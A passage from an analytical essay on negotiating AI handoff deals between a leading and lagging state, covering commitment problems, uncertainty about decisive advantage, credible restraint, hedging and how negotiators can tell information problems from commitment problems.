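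The effect may also be weaker than the standard models imply, because those models assume that states know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must estimate the shift from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often, and the paper's data on power shifts and wars between states support this. A sudden jump in one side's strength is less dangerous if the other side cannot tell whether it will last. Likewise, when an AI model's test scores jump, a rival cannot be sure the gain will last.

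### When doubt makes a promise easier to believe

Patell and Guest apply a similar argument to American promises. They consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This would be very hard if an adversary were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A deal would be difficult partly because a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A country that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Sacrifices made beforehand to show good faith are weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it prepares. Intentions can also change. A president who makes a promise sincerely might abandon it once domination looks easy, or a successor might.

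Other measures would reduce what the United States could gain by breaking its word, or make it harder to do so. It could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, but they would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and rapid growth could make today's fortunes look small. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Its adversaries would have to verify that these systems refused, that no secret systems existed, and that each generation would pass the restriction on to the next. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, so Patell and Guest regard such guarantees as speculative and suggest combining several weaker measures.

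Those weaker measures could be enough if the adversary is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether it would use one for trampling. Suppose Beijing would take drastic action only if it put the chance of being trampled above 20 percent. If it were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, Washington would have to persuade it that the chance of misuse was no more than 20 percent. If Beijing instead saw a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, it could put the chance of misuse as high as 80 percent and still not act. The promise also wouldn't need to last as long if Beijing expected to catch up later.

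This is compatible with the claim that uncertainty blocks deals, because Patell and Guest are trying to prevent an attack, and a handoff asks more of the laggard. Doubt about a decisive advantage gives the laggard less reason to strike, but also less reason to concede. The laggard that gave itself a 43 percent chance of winning in an earlier example might believe an American promise of restraint and still refuse to close its AI programme.

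Doubt about the future can help a handoff go through if the two sides broadly agree about the present. A laggard that accepts today's odds but is unsure whether the lead will compound may sign a deal that it would reject if it expected the lead to grow. But the leader may already know from its private records that the lead is compounding. It could then sign expecting to demand better terms later, so the deal might not last.

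Keeping some protection may therefore be safer for the laggard than relying on its doubts. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. If the declining state adopts limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions and can prevent war even when a large shift in power is coming.

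A laggard in AI might sign a deal while hardening its data centres and keeping a small research programme. If the leader cooperated despite these precautions, the laggard would have some reason to trust it. A deal that requires the laggard to stop all its research removes part of this protection, which makes the leader's good behaviour weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

### Telling the causes apart

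Negotiators who misidentify the obstacle could make it worse, for instance by publishing evidence that the lead compounds when the laggard fears the leader's future strength. The two sides' reactions to events during the talks can help negotiators tell the causes apart.

| Event during the talks | If private information is the obstacle | If commitment is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides receive new test results that they trust | Offers change, and usually move closer | Shares may change, but the dispute over guarantees remains |
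| Their confidential estimates of the odds turn out to match | A deal should follow soon | Talks stall over guarantees and the order of steps |
| The leader offers to pay earlier, with the same total value | Little effect | The laggard becomes more willing to sign |
| The leader accepts a verified limit on its future growth | The terms change | A deal may become possible for the first time |
| Somebody offers reliable enforcement | Little effect | The main obstacle disappears |

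A commitment problem is the better explanation for a failed deal when the two sides' estimates of the lead agree but they still argue about who must act first. Matching estimates matter most, because offers may also stay the same after new test results if the sides hold different theories and their estimates remain far apart. The quarrel over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan does not clearly show a commitment problem, because the two governments also disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last.

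Outsiders rarely see confidential estimates during talks, and public statements are a poor substitute. A leader that hopes to win outright might complain about weak guarantees because that sounds more reasonable than refusing to share. Spending is harder to fake, so a laggard that publicly dismissed the idea that a lead compounds, but was rushing to protect its data centres from a much stronger opponent, would probably be more worried than it admitted.

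When both causes are present, their patterns can also mix. Wolford and colleagues conclude that the behaviour typical of one cause should appear only when the other is absent. So if offers move further apart after a trusted disclosure, information could still have mattered, because the laggard might have learned from it that the leader would soon be too strong to be held to any agreement.

Delay is ambiguous too. The dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* includes a study of how states stall on purpose to improve their bargaining power. A leader whose position improves every month has that motive, but it may also be slow because its companies and legislators cannot agree. The laggard could propose that both sides freeze their largest training runs until the talks end. If the leader refused even though each side could verify the freeze, the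 laggard would have good reason to think the delay was deliberate. Without verification, a refusal would be much weaker evidence, because the leader might refuse only out of fear that the laggard would keep training in secret.
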